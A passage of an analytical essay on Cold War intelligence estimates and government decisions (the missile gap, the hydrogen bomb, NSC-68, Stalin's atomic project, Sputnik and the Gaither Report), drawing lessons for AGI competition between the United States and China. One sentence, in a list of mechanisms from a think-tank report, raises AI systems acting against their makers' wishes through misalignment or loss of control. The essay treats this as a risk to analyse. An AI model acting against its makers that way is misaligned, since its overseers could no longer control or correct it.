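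The U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended on 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a plane on its way to photograph suspected missile sites. In August the first fully successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs than all those flights combined. A mission in December covered an ICBM site for the first time, and photographs from June and July 1961 revealed two complexes. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, had meanwhile reported that the missile gap was a hoax. His report was not enough on its own, but it agreed with the photographs and was independent of them.

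In a memorandum prepared for President Kennedy on 6 September 1961, *Current Status of Soviet and Satellite Military Forces*, the CIA's acting director, Cabell, warned that the June figure of 50 to 100 Soviet launchers was probably too high. The CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, dated 21 September 1961, lowered the estimate to 10 to 25. The analysts believed they now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where deployment was most likely. The September range was still two and a half to six times too high, because they allowed for complexes they had not found. The later count was four, a number that an article in The American Prospect wrongly attributes to a 1961 estimate. The analysts' forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 was right.

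With only a couple of dozen missiles, the Soviet Union could destroy several American cities but posed a limited threat to the bombers and missiles that would retaliate. The United States had deployed its first ICBMs in 1959 and was by then well ahead.

### Why the estimates of 1949 and 1960 failed in opposite directions

In 1949 the CIA's estimate of the most probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb was almost four years too late. Its 1960 forecast of the number of Soviet missiles was nearly forty times too high. None of the usual explanations fits both errors well, whether institutional interest, worst-case reasoning, lack of data or mirror-imaging (assuming that a rival thinks and works as one's own side does).

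Institutional interest explains why the Air Force's forecast was the highest, but not why the others were also too high. A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, and the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, had the opposite incentive. Yet their 1960 forecast of 50 launchers for mid-1961 was also far too high. The CIA had no missiles to buy, and its forecast was much closer to the Air Force's than to the truth. The Navy's low figures may have reflected a habit of underestimating the Soviet Union rather than better judgement. Kaplan reports that the Navy's intelligence chief doubted for years that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, because he could not believe that anyone else had the ability.

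Worst-case reasoning can explain the 1957 and 1958 estimates of how many missiles the Soviet Union could build. From late 1959 the agencies tried to forecast how many it probably would build. When the secretary of defense, Thomas Gates, explained the change to Congress in January 1960, some senators suspected a trick to make the missile gap disappear. The new forecasts were lower but still far too high. In 1949, analysts had tried to err on the safe side, but the date they gave for the first Soviet atomic bomb was still too late.

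Mirror-imaging pushed the two estimates in different directions. Analysts modelled the Soviet bomb project on the American one, and so expected the bomb later than it came. A decade later they assumed that Soviet planners wanted a force that could destroy bomber bases, and so expected too many missiles. But comparison with the United States also gave one of the best clues that the missile forecasts were wrong. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, used American experience to work out that the forecast force would need hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps 500,000, and nobody could find signs of anything on that scale.

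Lack of data made both mistakes possible but did not determine whether the estimates were too high or too low. In each case the analysts guessed at something they could not observe, the supply of uranium in the 1940s and the decision to deploy the SS-6 in the 1950s, and then explained away the evidence against their guess. The same agencies did much better with medium-range missiles. In August 1960 they forecast 250 launchers for mid-1961, and their September 1961 estimate, supported by satellite photographs, was 250 to 300. The usual inference from tests to deployment worked because the Soviet Union had deployed those missiles in large numbers after testing them.

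Soviet behaviour mattered too, since the government had hidden its bomb project but boasted about its missiles. Analysts can do little about that except treat a rival's announcements as evidence of what it wants others to believe. They can also state which assumption most affects their estimate and what they would expect to see if it were false, and make sure that readers know about dissenting estimates. Strategists at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, tested their conclusions against a Soviet force of only 150 or 250 missiles and thought they were being cautious, because they did not know that some agencies were forecasting 50.

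### What AGI would be worth to the first state to have it

Governments now face a similar problem with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks. Writers disagree about the threshold, and a few think existing systems have passed it. The main dispute is about the size of the first-mover advantage, the benefit a state gains from having a technology before its rivals. Some people think AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its preferred outcomes on all rivals and keep doing so. The Air Force thought Soviet leaders wanted a similar advantage from their missiles.

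The case for a decisive advantage rests on AI that can do AI research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe the argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, though they oppose racing for such a lead. AI systems would help design better AI systems and chips, which would speed up the next round of research. They quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. If progress became ten times faster, a state that was eight months ahead would have a lead worth nearly seven years at the old pace. It might then be able to find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that let nothing through, so that the rival's nuclear weapons would no longer protect it.

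The political scientist James Fearon disputes this last step in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. A country could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival, however rich or inventive AGI made it, unless it could destroy all the rival's weapons first or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

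A disarming attack would require a great many things to go right, and the attacker would have no realistic way to test them together. Suppose the attacker has to destroy 200 submarines, bombers, mobile launchers and bunkers, and has a 99 per cent chance of success against each. The chance of destroying them all is about 13 per cent. If the chance of success against each rises to 99.9 per cent, the chance of destroying them all is 82 per cent, which leaves almost one chance in five that at least one survives to retaliate. The defender can make the attack harder by using decoys and moving its weapons at random.

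That calculation treats each attack as independent, which might not hold for a cyberattack on the whole command system. Fearon answers that states can disconnect these systems from outside networks more strictly than they do now. He also thinks a cyberattack would disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Against a perfect missile defence, a rival could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle bombs into the country by sea. He admits he has no answer to an AGI that could control the minds of a country's leaders.

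His argument is strongest against the prospect of a sudden victory over a state with well-protected nuclear forces. It is much less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons, and he accepts that AGI could help a state seize territory that its rival did not consider vital. The argument also depends on timing. The leader would need factories, trained crews and new equipment to turn its ideas into weapons, and an eight-month lead might run out first. Its rival would also need time to notice the danger and respond. Several countermeasures are old and fairly simple, which helps the defender, but a government that did not know it was behind might not start on them.

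Leaders may also act on fears that are technically mistaken. In the same collection as Fearon's chapter, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision makers believe the technology can do. A state that wrongly thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might attack to prevent it. Anyone estimating what AGI is worth therefore has to consider what the other side thinks it is worth. Rendall and colleagues expect the two sides to reach different answers because AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

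Jacob Stokes approaches the question from the other end in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. He argues that a state with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth, power and influence. The system would have to do specific, valuable tasks, and do them more cheaply than the alternatives. In some fields this might prove unworkable. He proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

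- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more control over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems act against their makers' wishes
- the political effects that follow from all this, at home and abroad

The fourth mechanism could leave the first state to build AGI worse off than if it had waited. An estimate that only compared capabilities would miss this. The list also makes it harder to treat one kind of power as a measure of the rest. The SS-6 was a technical success, but the Soviet Union converted it into very little military strength. It gained more politically, since Khrushchev's boasts worried Americans for years. An estimate of Soviet power in 1960 would have needed separate assessments of military strength and political influence.

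Stokes's framework does not quantify the five effects, so it cannot show whether together they would amount to a decisive advantage. It does give analysts more specific things to look for. Those concerned mainly with growth can watch whether the rival's firms are producing more with the same workers, while those concerned mainly with military power can look for new equipment and for units training with it. Stokes also warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither a single event nor visible to outsiders, in which case governments might have to judge these effects before anyone agreed that AGI existed.

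### The American lead and the dispute over distillation

The American and British government tests of 2026 put leading Chinese models roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones, depending on the skill tested. These tests measure what the models can do, much as the test of August 1957 showed what one missile could do. They do not measure how many copies each country can run, which depends on its computing power. Suppose a Chinese company matched the best American model tomorrow but had the chips to run only a tenth as many copies. The gap on the tests would be zero, but American companies could still put ten times as many copies to work on AI research or programming. A country with slightly weaker models could also gain more than its rival by using them more widely in its factories and armed forces.

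What the gap means also depends on how China has narrowed it. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report from November, cites an unnamed American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason China was closing the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July.

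If the American official is right, Chinese developers can follow closely but will find it hard to overtake, because they need a stronger model to learn from. Cutting off their access would then widen the gap. If most of their progress comes from their own research, cutting off access would achieve less, and China could make a breakthrough before any American company does.

Analysts could test the two explanations against each other. If distillation matters most, Chinese models should improve more slowly after American companies block the accounts used to copy their models, and should do worst at skills that no available American model has. A slowdown alone would not prove this, since a chip shortage could also cause one. If Chinese models kept improving at the old rate despite effective blocking, that would be strong evidence that the official's explanation was wrong.

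## Who decides: leaders, soldiers and scientists

People with different jobs and loyalties receive estimates of a rival's strength, and a government's response depends partly on which of them it asks. In the autumn of 1949, after the Soviet atomic test, American officials debated whether to develop a hydrogen bomb. They agreed on most of the technical facts but gave the president opposite advice.

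The weapon, known as the Super, was only an idea at the time. An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei. The Super would use an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused, which could release hundreds of times as much energy. President Truman apparently first heard of the idea in early October, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*. On 31 January 1950 he ordered the work to go ahead.

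### What the scientists advised

The General Advisory Committee, a panel of nine outside scientists and engineers chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, advised the Atomic Energy Commission. Eight of its members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October 1949. The committee wanted a strong response to the Soviet bomb. It asked the Commission to study ways of producing more uranium and plutonium for weapons, and to step up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. But no member would endorse a high-priority programme to build the Super (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

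Some of their reasons were technical. They thought an imaginative effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but only a full test could show whether a design worked. The power of a working design would be limited only by what a plane or ship could carry, because deuterium is cheap and adding more of it makes a bigger explosion.

The members expected the Super to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs but to damage only 20 to 100 times the area. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so a bomb 1,000 times as powerful reaches ten times as far and covers 100 times the area. A hundred atomic bombs, spread out, could therefore devastate about as much ground as one Super of that size. The members could not say whether the hundred bombs or the Super would be cheaper.

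Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They argued that its only purpose was to devastate a vast area, so using it would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians. They doubted that the Soviet Union could build one within ten years and did not believe that an American programme would deter it from trying. If the Soviet Union did attack with one, they thought the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals.

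The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used stronger language, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they would let the American commitment not to develop it depend on the Soviet answer. They wanted the president to invite other countries to join the pledge. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect a test, even without inspectors. American planes had collected debris from a Soviet atomic test eight weeks before.

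The majority was wrong about the ten years. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion, and in November 1955 it tested a full hydrogen bomb. The claim about reprisals is harder to dismiss, because it depended on how many atomic bombs the United States had and whether its planes could deliver them, not on when the Soviets succeeded.

### How the question reached Truman

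The Atomic Energy Commission ordinarily decided on new types of weapon itself, after consulting the Defense Department. Its five members opposed the hydrogen bomb by three to two, but they referred the decision to Truman instead of rejecting the weapon themselves. Lilienthal (1949), the Commission's chairman and one of the three opponents, explained in *Memorandum for the President by the United States Atomic Energy Commission* that the weapon was too destructive for the Commission to settle the matter alone. He added that the commissioners felt bound to discuss diplomacy and public opinion as well as cost and feasibility.

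All five commissioners accepted that the Soviets could probably build a Super in about the same time as the Americans, a less comfortable view than Oppenheimer's majority held. They also accepted that Supers might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy by 1956. Lilienthal concluded that the weapon would add nothing to American strength and would persuade much of the world that the country was resigned to war. Gordon Dean thought that renouncing it would hand the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling such weapons, and to build the Super if that failed. Henry Smyth, a physicist, preferred to begin by refusing to build it, partly because a refusal would be easier to reverse than an order to go ahead at full speed.

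The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) opened their short position paper of 23 November with the claim that a Soviet thermonuclear weapon without an American one "would be intolerable". They thought that the weapon might deter war and would make American planning more flexible, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building it. According to the encyclopedia entry *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, they also warned Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, that the scientists were exceeding their jurisdiction by advising on strategy. The complaint had some merit, but the chiefs had also gone outside their own field by declaring that the military case "decisively" outweighed any moral objection.

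Much of the disagreement came from comparing different futures. Oppenheimer's majority compared a world in which the United States started building the Super with one in which it set an example by refusing, while the Joint Chiefs compared a world in which both countries had the Super with one in which only the Soviet Union did. The chiefs' comparison was the right one if the Soviets were going ahead whatever the United States did, and Soviet physicists had been studying a hydrogen bomb since at least 1948. But the chiefs did not explain why a large atomic stockpile would fail to deter a country that had a few Supers.

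Supporters of the weapon also bypassed the official advisers. Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, campaigned for it, and the Commission complained that several scientists had become "missionaries". Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, toured the laboratories and then wrote to Truman. In *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President*, he called the choice one of the gravest ever to confront an American president. Strauss, in Atomic Archive's *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, pointed out that some scientists now opposing the Super had told the government in June 1945 that thermonuclear reactions were among the most important subjects to study.

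Truman referred the question to a special committee of the National Security Council, made up of Johnson, Lilienthal and the secretary of state, Dean Acheson. Nobody from Oppenheimer's panel was a member. Johnson's military advisers wanted the weapon and Lilienthal did not, so Acheson's position mattered a great deal. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (Poole, 1998) describes the committee's discussions as long and sometimes emotional. The committee recommended that the Commission find out whether the weapon was feasible, with the Commission and the Defense Department setting the pace together. State and Defense would meanwhile review the whole of American strategy.

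Truman accepted this the same day. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) justified the decision by his duty as commander in chief to make sure the country could defend itself against any possible aggressor. He said the Commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. The wording made the step sound routine. He had complained of "being blitzed into the thing by the military establishment", but according to *History Today* he never had much doubt about the outcome. His reasoning was close to that of the Joint Chiefs, and he did not publicly answer the argument that atomic bombs were enough.

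Truman also did not encourage anyone else to discuss it. The scientists had wanted enough information declassified for the public to understand the choice, but Truman's letter to Lilienthal (*Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, 1950) barred the release of any further official information without the president's approval.

The four months of argument probably delayed the programme little. In August 1950 scientists at Los Alamos still could not say whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible, according to the laboratory's *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950). Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design only in early 1951, and the first full test followed in November 1952. The physicist Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the overruled advisers had been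 basically correct.

Truman had improvised the three-man committee for one decision, but it was becoming the usual way to handle questions about thermonuclear weapons. A 1952 Pentagon memorandum, in the State Department's *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, proposed that the committee reconsider how fast the work should go.

### NSC-68 and the money

The special committee realised that an order to find out whether the bomb would work might settle more than that question. The opening of the National Security Council's *NSC 68* includes the committee's warning that a successful test would greatly increase the pressure to stockpile the weapon. The committee also thought nobody could judge when to use such a weapon without reviewing strategy as a whole. Truman ordered that review on 31 January, at the same time as he ordered work on the bomb, so it came too late to guide that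 decision.

Paul Nitze, the head of the State Department's planning staff, chaired the drafting group. Poole writes that the military side began with optimistic assumptions about Soviet strength, chosen to fit the existing budget. Nitze's staff took a darker view, and the officers soon adopted it. The change was probably easy for them, since the Joint Chiefs already thought their budgets too low.

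The group considered carrying on as before, withdrawing to the Western Hemisphere, preventive war, and a rapid military, political and economic build-up. It chose the build-up, to be ready before 1954, when the CIA believed the Soviet Union could have 200 atomic bombs. Members privately agreed that yearly military spending should rise from $13 billion to $35 billion or even $50 billion, but the paper they sent Truman gave no cost estimate.

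Johnson had staked his reputation on cutting defence spending, and he knew almost nothing of the draft until a meeting on 22 March. In the fourteen minutes the meeting lasted, he banged his fist on the table, refused to hear the conclusions, and accused the State Department of having already prepared a press release. Two weeks later he endorsed the paper anyway, because Nitze had won the support of the Joint Chiefs and the civilian heads of the three services without his help.

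Truman was more careful. On 12 April he said he would not "buy a pig in a poke" and asked what the proposals would cost. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* points out that approval meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere, while outright rejection would have let critics call him soft on communism. His request also brought in officials whom the drafting group had left out. The Budget Bureau objected that dividing the world into freedom and slavery was unrealistic. It thought the Soviets' most potent weapon outside eastern Europe was revolt against poverty and inequality, which American bombers could do little about. It also thought the paper undervalued American strength at sea and in the air.

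On 4 May Truman told reporters that the next defence budget would be smaller. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June. The table gives the new spending authority Truman requested and the total Congress approved for fiscal year 1951 (July 1950 to June 1951). The last figure comes from Truman (1951) and the others from Poole.

| Date | Budget | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| January 1950 | Original request for 1951 | 12.8 |
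| 24 July 1950 | First addition | 10.5 |
| 4 August 1950 | Second addition | 1.2 |
| 1 December 1950 | Third addition | 16.8 |
| 6 January 1951 | Total approved for 1951 | 43.0 |
| 30 April 1951 | Request for 1952 | 60.7 |

The Korean War led to the increase in military spending, though much of the money was not for fighting it. The National Security Council adopted NSC-68's conclusions as policy in September 1950. In December, after China entered the war, Truman approved bringing the paper's 1954 military targets forward to June 1952. He told Congress in April 1951 that the main emphasis of the new budget was on preparing for an all-out war, which was NSC-68's programme.

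NSC-68 had much less effect by itself than it did after the invasion of South Korea. On 3 July 1950 the Joint Chiefs approved the last plan they had drawn up without allowing for Korea. It called for 12 army divisions and 69 air wings by 1954, up from 10 and 48. By December the targets were 18 and 95. Acheson later doubted that any impressive expansion would have happened without the invasion. The invasion made the spending politically possible, and NSC-68 gave officials a justification and a direction for it. They might have bought a rather different force if Nitze's group had not already done its work.

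### The Soviet decision after Hiroshima

Stalin had faced a similar problem four and a half years earlier and responded in two weeks. The Soviet Union had started a small atomic project in 1942–43, prompted by its own scientists and by intelligence about British and American work. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, pleaded with Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief, for more support, according to the Wilson Center. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. On 20 August the State Defense Committee (1945), the small wartime body through which Stalin ran the country, put the whole effort under a Special Committee chaired by Beria.

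Stalin's decree gave that committee control of everything from uranium mines, including those in Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia, to the finished bomb. The committee could issue orders to any ministry, had its own budget, and took decisions needing government approval straight to Stalin. The decree also gave Beria control of all foreign intelligence on the subject. No outside organisation could interfere with the project's factories and institutes, or ask what they were doing, without special permission. Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of state planning, was the official best placed to object to the expense. The decree made him a member of the committee and required him to set up an office to supply the project.

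Only two of the nine members were scientists, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, though a separate technical council had many more. Nobody represented the army or navy command. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and not to look for the cheapest methods. *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (Kurchatov, 1946) also records promises of country houses and cars for scientists, and doubts about whether Kapitsa and several other physicists were working for the good of the motherland.

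The Soviet Union tested its bomb four years and nine days after the decree. Central authority must have helped, because the project could take people, factories and electricity from a war-wrecked country without bargaining for each of them. It is hard to say how much time this saved, since Soviet spies had also obtained details of the American design. Stalin's two-week response is also less impressive given that Kurchatov had struggled for support for two and a half years before it. The system reacted quickly once the leader was convinced, but scientists had few ways to convince him.

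A drawback of the Soviet system was that it lost people who disagreed. Kapitsa openly criticised Beria, and on 17 August 1946 he lost the directorship of his institute and went under house arrest, according to Nuremberg Media's *Soviet Physicist Pyotr Kapitsa Arrested* (2021). Stalin interceded, which kept the conditions mild. The United States later turned against a dissenting adviser too. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reported that a government lawyer made Oppenheimer defend his 1949 advice at a 1954 hearing on his security clearance, which he lost. But Oppenheimer had been able to give that advice in full, and Truman had it in front of him when he decided.

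This also held back Soviet doctrine. Beria's committee had orders to build a bomb, but nobody on it was responsible for working out what the bomb was for. Soviet officers could not seriously debate how nuclear weapons changed war until after Stalin died in 1953. The Americans took months longer to choose, but they produced both a weapons programme and a written strategy, although the strategy should have come first.

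### Where doctrine comes from

Political scientists disagree about who usually changes military doctrine. Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), studied Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. He argued that armed forces resist changing how they operate until civilian leaders, alarmed by a foreign threat, force them to. In the late 1930s, for example, British ministers made the Royal Air Force, which was devoted to bombing, spend more of its money on fighters.

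Stalin's decree fits Posen's account well, since a shock from abroad led a political leader to impose a huge new programme. NSC-68 fits only in part. Civilians wrote most of it and the money came when the threat grew, but the main obstacles were Truman and Johnson, also civilians, while the Joint Chiefs were glad to have more money. The hydrogen bomb almost reverses Posen's account, because the military asked for the new weapon and a panel of civilian scientists resisted it.

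Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) gives officers a much larger role. In its account, a respected senior officer sees that war is changing, works out a new way to fight, and creates a career path so that younger officers who master it can rise to command. The US Navy developed aircraft carriers roughly like this between the wars. Because the process depends on promotions, it can take a generation, so it cannot explain the much faster decisions of 1945 and 1950. It might still explain what the services did with hydrogen bombs once they had them, which is important for doctrine.

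Kimberly Marten Zisk also thought officers could change doctrine without civilians forcing them to, but for a different reason. In *Engaging the Enemy* (1993) she showed that Soviet officers after 1955 studied new American and NATO ways of fighting and revised their own plans in response. The Joint Chiefs' paper of November 1949 also focuses on the rival, but the Chiefs were reacting to a weapon the Soviets might build and knew almost nothing about how Soviet commanders would use it. In Moscow in 1945, the officers who might have reacted were not on the committee. These cases therefore hardly test her theory, which may apply better once a rival has had a technology long enough to train with it.

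In *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), Matthew Evangelista argues that new weapons in the United States start with scientists and middle-ranking officials, who recruit allies in the services and Congress and wait for a foreign threat that lets them win over the president. In the Soviet Union, by his account, secrecy and central control stifled such initiatives until a foreign advance alarmed the leaders, who then ordered a massive response. Teller, Strauss and McMahon followed the American pattern almost exactly, using the Soviet test as their opportunity. Kurchatov's appeals went unanswered before the decree, which fits the Soviet pattern.

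Evangelista's theory is about weapons, however, whereas NSC-68 was a strategy that a small staff wrote on the president's orders. His account also makes it easy to overlook that American scientists lobbied on both sides in 1949. The supporters had better access to Congress and the military, while the opponents had the official advisory panel on their side. For a new technology, Evangelista's theory is more useful for predicting who will raise the alarm and through what channels. Posen's is more useful for predicting when a government will pay for a response, if we drop the assumption that soldiers are holding it back.

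### When companies hold the expertise

Private organisations were already involved in 1949. Universities and companies ran many of the Commission's laboratories and plants under contract, and Oliver Buckley, one of the six scientists in Oppenheimer's majority, was president of Bell Telephone Laboratories. But the government owned the weapons, the uranium and the secrets. It had also chosen its advisers, none of whom were selling the weapon they were advising on.

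Companies own the leading AI models and employ most of the people who understand them. A president who wanted to know what a rival's new system could do would probably have to ask these companies, which compete with that rival and may also want government contracts or lighter regulation. In the dispute over distillation, for example, some of the best evidence of how much Chinese developers copied is in the usage records of American companies, and those companies would benefit if Washington restricted their Chinese competitors.

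A company with a stake in the answer can still know things that nobody else does. Thomas Lanphier, whose company was building the Atlas missile, exposed a real flaw in the CIA's missile forecast when he questioned how few tests the Soviets had made. He wrongly concluded that they must be hiding tests, a conclusion that favoured his company. Officials would do well to ask companies for their measurements and methods and draw their own conclusions. That requires government scientists who can repeat at least some of the companies' tests, as the American and British institutes now do with published Chinese models. Asking several competing companies the same question separately would also help, although they may all benefit from making the rival look strong.

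The other difficulty is deciding who can commit the state. No laboratory could have started a serious hydrogen bomb programme in 1949 without the government, since the bomb needed tritium from government reactors. Oppenheimer's panel asked the Commission to make clear to its contractors that new reactors would not count as a step towards the hydrogen bomb. An AI company, however, can train a much stronger model, publish its weights or cut off foreign customers on its own authority. The rival government may take any of these actions as national policy and doubt any denial. A doctrine could require companies to give notice before certain steps, and name the official who would explain to the rival which actions were the government's.

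A president who decides to match a rival also needs companies to do the work, and they may have other plans for their engineers and computers. General George Marshall, who had replaced Johnson as secretary of defense, faced this problem in December 1950. Congress had voted billions for rearmament, but Marshall told its leaders that the army was struggling to place contracts because it had no legal authority to put military orders ahead of civilian ones. He called this "the crucial point of the whole program". A government that expects to rely on AI companies in a crisis would need to settle beforehand what it can order them to do, under which law, and who signs the order.

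## How public alarm changes the response

In September 1949 President Truman had more than two weeks to weigh the evidence of a Soviet atomic bomb before he told the public. President Eisenhower had no such time when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The Soviet government announced the launch about two hours later, and Americans could look for the satellite themselves. Congress, the newspapers and voters began judging the government's response before officials had worked one out.

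### The warning of 1955

In May 1955, more than two years before Sputnik, the National Security Council's planning board considered what would happen if the Soviet Union launched a satellite first. Its draft policy, NSC 5520, survives with the council's *Implications of the Soviet Earth Satellite for U.S. Security* (1957), a memorandum from the week after Sputnik. NSC 5520 proposed launching a satellite of 5 to 10 pounds by 1958, for about $20 million. It predicted "considerable prestige and psychological benefits" for whichever country was first. It also predicted that people would see a launch as evidence that a country could probably build intercontinental missiles, and that if the Soviet Union was first, America's allies might become less willing to stand up to it.

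The programme that Eisenhower approved did little to address this warning. The satellite was not to delay missiles or other major defence projects, and it had to fit into an international year of scientific research that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. The drafters also wanted the scientific setting to help establish that a satellite could legally pass over any country without permission. NASA lists the prestige of launching first among the council's unstated aims. But Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told the council after Sputnik that being first had never been a major objective. He had an obvious reason to say so after the Soviet launch, though the programme's low priority supports his claim.

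Money was not the main obstacle. In *The President's News Conference* of 9 October, Eisenhower (1957) recalled that the approved cost had risen from $22 million to $66 million and then $110 million, as scientists asked for better instruments and tracking stations. Nobody had asked for money to speed up the work. The government had forecast the political effect of a Soviet launch quite accurately, but its plan dealt only with launching an American satellite.

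### Eisenhower's assessment

The minutes of the National Security Council (1957) for 10 October show a fairly calm group. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, said the launch of Sputnik had not been a surprise, because the intelligence agencies had estimated a year earlier that the Soviet Union could do it at any time after November 1957. Quarles thought it revealed more skill in long-range rocketry than they had given the Soviets credit for. He also thought the Soviet Union had helped the United States by establishing the legal principle it wanted, that satellites may fly over other countries, since Sputnik had flown over practically every country and none had protested.

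Eisenhower expected the people in the room to face congressional committees and reporters, and told them to answer that the country had a good plan and would stick to it. Arthur Larson, who ran the government's overseas information agency, was uneasy. He argued that if the United States kept losing such contests the damage would add up, so perhaps it should try to be first with a manned satellite or a flight to the moon, though he said he was not sure he believed this himself. Eisenhower replied that the country could not set out to beat the Russians in every field of science, and that what mattered was a military posture they would respect.

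Eisenhower said publicly that Sputnik raised his apprehensions about security "not one iota". He was right that the satellite was not a weapon. It proved that the Soviets had a powerful rocket, but not that they could hit a target with it. He was much less convincing when he told reporters that satellites that could observe the ground were a long way off. American satellites were photographing Soviet missile sites within about three years.

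On 8 October Eisenhower also asked the outgoing secretary of defense to have the Army prepare one of its Jupiter-C rockets to launch a satellite, in case the official programme, the Navy's Vanguard, failed. He did not mention this precaution publicly. According to American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air*, the order took a month to reach the arsenal that had the rocket. He refused a Democratic senator's demand for a special session of Congress. American Heritage recounts that he also declined to make a televised speech because he did not want to look alarmed.

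The public may have been less frightened than is usually claimed. *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears* describes a mixed press, in which some commentators backed the administration and others called its critics unfair. But politicians did not need a general panic to act. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, started planning an investigation on the night of the launch, according to one of his aides, and saw the launch as an issue that could help his party and his career.

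### The Gaither Report and the refusal to build shelters

On 3 November the Soviet Union launched a second satellite, with a dog aboard. Four days later the National Security Council heard a secret report on how to survive a nuclear war, which became known as the Gaither Report after the first chairman of the panel that produced it. More than ninety people had worked on it. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, council members had ordered the report in April, six months before Sputnik, as part of a review of civil defence.

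The Security Resources Panel (1957) thought that a surprise attack could destroy the American bomber force on the ground. It warned that Soviet missiles might make this danger critical by 1959 or early 1960. The measures it considered most urgent would cost $19 billion over five years. They included keeping perhaps 500 bombers ready to take off within the available warning time, spreading the others over more airfields, and raising the planned initial force of intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600. A second set, to protect civilians, would cost another $25 billion. Together the two sets would cost nearly $9 billion a year, when the whole defence budget was $38 billion.

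Most of the second sum was for shelters against fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion spreads downwind. The National Security Council took up that proposal on 16 January 1958. Leo Hoegh, the head of civil defence, argued that $22.5 billion, or about $125 a person, might save 50 million lives. Nearly everyone else opposed a programme on that scale, for very different reasons:

- John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, thought that digging in would weaken the country's will to retaliate and make its allies, who could not afford such shelters, feel abandoned.
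- Neil McElroy, the new secretary of defense, wanted to spend the money on weapons. He doubted that city taxpayers would pay for shelters that could not protect them from the blast, unless the administration gave them "a terrific scare".
- Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, pointed out that the Soviet Union might be tempted to attack before the shelters were finished.
- Richard Nixon, the vice president, supposed that shelters would reduce the dead from 60 million to 40 million. He thought the United States would be finished in either case.

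Eisenhower agreed that a war on that scale would leave "two wounded giants doing nothing". The council decided not to start the national programme, and recorded that cost was not the deciding reason. Cost must still have influenced the decision, because the Budget Bureau calculated that the panel's most urgent measures would leave a surplus over five years, while adding the shelters would produce a $19 billion deficit.

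Hoegh had wanted $750 million for the first year. By the summer, he had about $11 million for research, planning and similar measures, according to the State Department's *Briefing note for the 372d NSC meeting*.

The refusal shows that public alarm did not help every measure equally. Sputnik made Americans worry that they were behind in rockets and science, and shelters would not help them catch up. McElroy's home town had recently voted down a modest bond for civil defence.

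Later in the same meeting, Allen Dulles reported that the Soviet Union had not tested an intercontinental missile since early September. Eisenhower guessed that the Soviets were having trouble with the missile. The administration probably could not have mentioned the pause in public without revealing how closely it was watching Soviet tests, so its critics never had to answer it.

### What the government adopted

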